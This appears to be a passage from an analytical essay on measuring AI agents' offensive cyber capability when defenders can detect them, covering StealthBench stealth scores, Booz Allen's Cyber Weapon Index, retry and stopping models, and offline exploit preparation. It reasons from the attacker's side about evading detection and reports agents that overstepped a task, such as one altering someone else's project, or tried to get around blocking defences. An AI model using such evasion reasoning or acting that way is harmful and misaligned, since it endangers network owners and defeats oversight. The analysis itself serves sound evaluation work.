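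Cheap attempts are less valuable to an attacker when they can be detected. Suppose each attempt has a 0.05 chance of success (p) and a 0.05 chance of detection (d), and a fall in computing prices lets the attacker afford 20 attempts instead of 10. The chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.64 without a defender, but only from 0.33 to 0.44 with one. Even free computing couldn't raise it above 0.50 with a defender.

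### How careful agents are by default

StealthBench comes closer than most tests to measuring quietness. Dawson and Wood used AI judges to look for mistakes that could expose an attacker, such as mishandled credentials and unnecessary activity. Agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs from July 2026, but only 43.8% of all runs were solved without a serious mistake. The judges therefore found serious mistakes in more than a third of the successful runs.

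The second and third columns of the table follow from the published counts. The fourth gives each of the 14 tasks equal weight, and the last leaves out unsolved runs.

| Model | Solved | Solved stealthily | Solved stealthily, tasks weighted equally | Stealthy share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 44% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 43% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 45% | 66% |
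| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 35% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 61% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 35% | 30% | 85% |

Kimi K3 solved the largest share of its runs, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of stealthy success, at 53.8%. Chance could easily explain the order of the top three, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from about 45% to 63%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks seventh by solve rate but fifth by stealthy success.

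The scores depend on how each model's runs are spread over the tasks, because tasks with more runs count more. Dawson and Wood argue that unequal numbers of runs don't bias the comparison, since each score is a share of the model's own runs, but this doesn't correct for an uneven spread. Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks where it ever succeeded stealthily, and between five and nine on each of the others. If every task counts equally, its score falls to 45%, and Nemotron, which had five runs on every task, moves up to fourth, only five points behind Opus 4.8.

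A patient attacker might prefer a model near the bottom of the list. If defenders detected none of the unsolved runs, Trinity, from the American company Arcee, would eventually succeed in 85% of campaigns and Opus 4.8 in 66%. If they detected every unsolved run, Trinity would succeed in 35% and Opus 4.8 in 54%. Both scenarios assume that every mistake the judges found in a successful run would have led to detection before the success. The models' order therefore depends on how detectable the failed runs were, which the published scoreboard doesn't show. The judges' verdicts on those runs are public, so an evaluator could use them to narrow the range.

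Trinity's clean record may also be due to the tasks it could solve. Of its 40 stealthy successes, 33 came from four tasks on which the eight models averaged more than 80%. In general, the task mattered more than the model. Every run on one task ended in a stealthy success. On another, agents succeeded in 70% of runs but never stealthily, and on four tasks no model had a stealthy success. A different set of tasks could have changed every score in the table by more than the gap between the best and worst models.

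StealthBench has only 14 tasks, based on 11 real incidents, so it can't show how careful agents are in general. It also tested only the agents' default behaviour, because the instructions didn't mention stealth.

The three judges are among the eight models tested. They reached unanimous verdicts on 88% of runs, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but no human experts checked the verdicts and the runs included no monitoring tool. Some of the mistakes might never raise an alert. Others mainly help investigators identify the attacker. In the stopping model, this raises L, the attacker's loss from detection, and leaves d unchanged.

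### Newer models may not be quieter

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two generations of OpenAI models tested in September 2026. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On short evasion tasks, it rose only from 51% to 52%.

The evasion tasks belong to a suite of only 22 challenges in three areas, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. A success rate on such tasks also doesn't give a value for d, because it doesn't measure how often a security team would have stopped a whole intrusion. The result is still a reason to doubt that agents automatically become harder to detect as they become more skilled.

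More skill can increase the danger to monitored networks even if d doesn't change. Suppose d is 0.20 for both models, and each model's success rate on the scenarios approximates p. The long-run chance of success then rises from 0.57 to 0.75. To achieve the same improvement without more skill, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to reduce d to about 0.09. But it is a guess that d stayed the same. A more skilled agent may be detected more often because it gets further into a network and has more chances to reveal itself, or less often because it needs fewer tries at each step.

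### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps on monitored machines, and any failed step leads to detection. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.95^10, or 60%, of its intrusions. At 99% per step, it will complete 90%. Over 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the completion rates fall to 19% and 72%.

In an undefended test, much of this difference disappears because the agent can repeat a failed step. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20% of steps but always recovers, so it completes every undefended run. On a monitored network where a quarter of its mistakes lead to detection, it has a 5% chance of being stopped at each step and will complete about 60% of ten-step intrusions. Recovering from mistakes is still useful there, but avoiding them is more valuable.

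If the agent can retry a step after an undetected failure, the p/d rule applies to each step. When each try succeeds with probability a and leads to detection with probability b, the agent gets through the step with probability a/(a + b). Raising that probability from 95% to 99% requires the ratio of successes to detections, a/b, to rise about fivefold, from 19 to 99.

An agent gains about as much from finding a route with half as many monitored steps as from halving its failure rate at each step. With ten steps and a 95% chance of success at each, it has a 60% chance of completing the intrusion. Cutting the route to five steps raises that to 77%, while halving the failure rate raises it to 78%. An agent that plans well can therefore be more dangerous than one that carries out each step slightly better.

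Agents have become much more reliable in tests that don't penalise detection. Small improvements at each step can produce a large jump in the overall score. If each of Irregular's scenarios had ten equally difficult steps, an increase in the success rate per step from 88% to 95% would account for the rise in the overall score from 27% to 59%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models did substantially better than this trend. If the risk of failure is the same for each unit of length, doubling the length means halving that risk. At that rate, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% would take about 11 months. It is unknown whether the risk of detection falls at the same rate, because an agent can also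 complete longer tasks by getting better at recovering from mistakes that defenders could notice.

### Booz Allen's test on a live network

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, also measures how far agents get through a long attack. It introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks 18 models based on two tests. In one, models look for weaknesses in software without seeing its source code. In the other, they attack a Windows network in seven stages, from reconnaissance to full administrative control, both with and without a stolen employee login. The firm uses logs, network traffic and intrusion-detection sensors to check how far each model got.

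Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 86 in the network test, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 56. With the stolen login, Mythos took control of the network in every attempt. The report lists three other models as reaching full control but credits only Mythos with being able to carry out the whole attack. Sanabria (2026) concludes in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that the other models reached full control only occasionally and that full marks require doing so reliably. This difference matters a great deal if a failed attempt can end the campaign, but ordinary pass@k with many attempts would make it look unimportant.

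Booz Allen published a new edition of the report, with an addendum that replaces the original rankings where noted. As Sanabria reads the revised charts, GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in scoring full marks less than a week after the first release.

By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, having gained full control in every attempt, with and without the login. The highest network score among Chinese models had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. The model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on an attacker's own computer, where no provider can block or monitor its use.

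Booz Allen calls the network "defended" but describes no penalty for triggering alerts and no security team that responds to them. Sanabria assumes there were no active defenders. The network score is therefore better evidence about success when nobody responds than about p on a monitored network. But the firm has sensor data and a transcript for every run, so it could publish how many alerts each model raised and estimate when various defenders would have stopped the model.

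Reliability also depends on the software around the model. In the main test, each model issued commands one at a time without supporting software. Booz Allen also connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, and it then performed about as well as Mythos. An attack harness gives a model tools and memory and helps it recover from failures. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, which had finished 15th of 18 without the harness.

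A harness could raise d as well as p. The agent may leave more traces if the harness helps mainly by letting it recover and try again, but fewer if the harness keeps it from pursuing irrelevant steps. An evaluator should measure both rates in the same setup, with the strongest harness that an attacker is likely to have.

### Work the defender can't see

The defender doesn't see failed attempts on an attacker's own copy of the target's software, so ordinary pass@k is still the right measure for this part of an attack. The detection-adjusted version is the right measure for steps that the defender monitors.

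Suppose an agent has to find an exploit for a program and succeeds in 5% of its tries. If it searches on the live target and each try has a 10% chance of detection, it will succeed in a third of campaigns. If it searches on its own copy instead, it has a 95% chance of finding an exploit in 60 tries. Even if the exploit works on the real target only 80% of the time, its chance of success with a single live attempt is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. At $10 a try, the search on the copy would cost at most $600.

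Detection risk therefore makes offline skill more valuable, because that skill lets an agent replace monitored steps with ones the defender can't see. Retries that take little effort also keep their full value offline. An evaluator should label each step of a test as offline or monitored and choose the matching formula. If a test has both kinds of steps, the evaluator can multiply the two results, provided that success at one stage doesn't change the odds of success at the next.

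Models are quickly getting better at the parts of hacking that can be done offline. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives models real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category. An attacker could do much of this work on their own equipment. In one case, GPT-6 Astra tested an attack on databases it controlled before using it once on the target, a message on a phone.

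Booz Allen's index scores offline and live skill separately, but its overall score averages the two, which hides differences that matter to an attacker. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1 both score 38 overall in the original ranking. Kimi scored 38 in each half, while Muse Spark scored 20 for finding weaknesses and 56 for attacking the network. Kimi might be the better choice for an attacker who can prepare offline and needs only a brief live attack. Muse Spark might suit an attacker who already has a stolen password and expects little monitoring. Without alert counts, it is impossible to say how effective either model's live skill would be against a defender who responds.

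Finding real weaknesses was much harder than finding planted ones. In Booz Allen's first round, only Anthropic's models found a real weakness in a large piece of software, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The October leader, Claude Opus 5, has since set a new record for finding weaknesses in real software.

An attacker who practises on a copy of a company's software may still not know the company's passwords, its network layout or how its staff react to alerts. Learning these things usually requires contact with the target, so good offline preparation shortens the monitored part of an intrusion but seldom removes it. No published test has measured how many monitored steps preparation saves.

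### Speed and the time to respond

Speed helps an agent if it can finish before the defender acts. The next table gives the chance that it does, assuming that analysts recognise one alert per run, the alert comes at a random moment, and their response ends the run. The first two run lengths are the median and the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, and the third is hypothetical.

| Length of run | Response after 20 minutes | Response after 4 hours | Response after 2 days |
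|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 hours | 2% | 26% | 100% |
| 5 h 18 min | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Speed matters most against a defender who takes a few hours to respond, for example because the alert waits in a queue or until the morning. A defender who responds within 20 minutes, like the water operator in CISA's exercise, would still stop most one-hour runs. A faster agent gains nothing against a defender who takes two days, because the slower agent would have finished anyway.

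Working faster can also make an agent trigger more alerts. Suppose halving the length of a run from 15.4 to 7.7 hours doubles the number of recognised alerts from one to two. If defenders take four hours to respond, the agent finishes first only if both alerts come in the last four hours of the run. The chance of that is 27%, about the same as the slower agent's 26% chance of finishing first. A fast agent that creates a lot of network activity may therefore be no harder to stop than a slow one.

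A faster agent can also make more attempts in the same period, but this helps much more if the agent is rarely detected. In one week, an attacker could make 10 attempts of 15.4 hours or 31 of 5 hours 18 minutes. For agent B from the stopping model, which has p = 0.10 and d = 0.02, going from 10 attempts to 31 raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.82. For agent A, with p = 0.30 and d = 0.30, the chance stays at 0.50 because its campaigns rarely reach 10 attempts.

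The run times are measurements, but their effect on detection is only a prediction because, as Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching the runs. To test the prediction, an evaluator would need to record when alerts occurred as well as how long the runs lasted, and compare fast and slow runs by the same model, since comparing different models would mix the effects of speed and skill.

### Knowing when to stop

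An agent with good judgement recognises when another attempt isn't worth the risk. Suppose again that half of all targets give agent A its usual odds, with p and d both 0.30. The other half have the same d but no weakness the agent can find. The attacker gains four times as much from success as it loses from detection, and computing is free. The table compares three ways of deciding when to stop, with payoffs as multiples of L.

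| Policy | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop voluntarily | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stop after two quiet failures | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Recognise hopeless targets in advance and avoid them | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Stopping after two failures raises the attacker's payoff by half, although it lowers the chance of success. Choosing targets well triples the payoff without losing any successes. This kind of judgement would matter little in an undefended test, where an attack on a hopeless target only uses up computing time.

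A score that counts successes therefore does not measure good judgement, even if it adjusts for detection. In this example, detection-adjusted pass@k with no limit on attempts falls from 0.25 to 0.21 when the agent learns to stop. Evaluators who want to measure judgement need the payoff score.

The limited evidence suggests that agents don't stop well by default. Dawson and Wood examined eight runs in which an agent succeeded but exposed itself. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached its goal harmlessly but kept testing and altered someone else's project. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but seemed to mean saving its remaining requests for further attempts. Other agents recognised that a defence was blocking them and tried to get around it without considering whether to stop.

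Dawson and Wood chose these runs because they showed the agents' reasoning clearly, so the runs can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete or made up afterwards. The test setup may have contributed to the behaviour, since it cut off any command after 30 seconds while some of the limits required a 60-second wait. Solving the task never required waiting, but the cutoff would have made waiting awkward for an agent that had run into a limit.

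Judgement may also mean deciding which information to trust. Booz Allen reports that defences built to mislead and obstruct attacking agents reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web notes that the firm released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. If such a defence cut p from 0.30 to 0.015 and the defender still caught the same share of attempts (d = 0.05), the long-run chance of success would fall from 0.86 to 0.23. An agent that recognised the deception would keep more of its original p. The published figure doesn't show whether any agents did, or how many the defenders detected.

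An evaluator could measure judgement directly by including some targets with no known weakness and allowing the agent to give up at any time. The instructions would have to state the reward for success and the penalty for detection, because the best time to stop depends on both. The evaluator could then compare the agent's payoff with that of a simple rule, such as stopping after two undetected failures. Agents that do no better than the rule would gain little from choosing when to stop.
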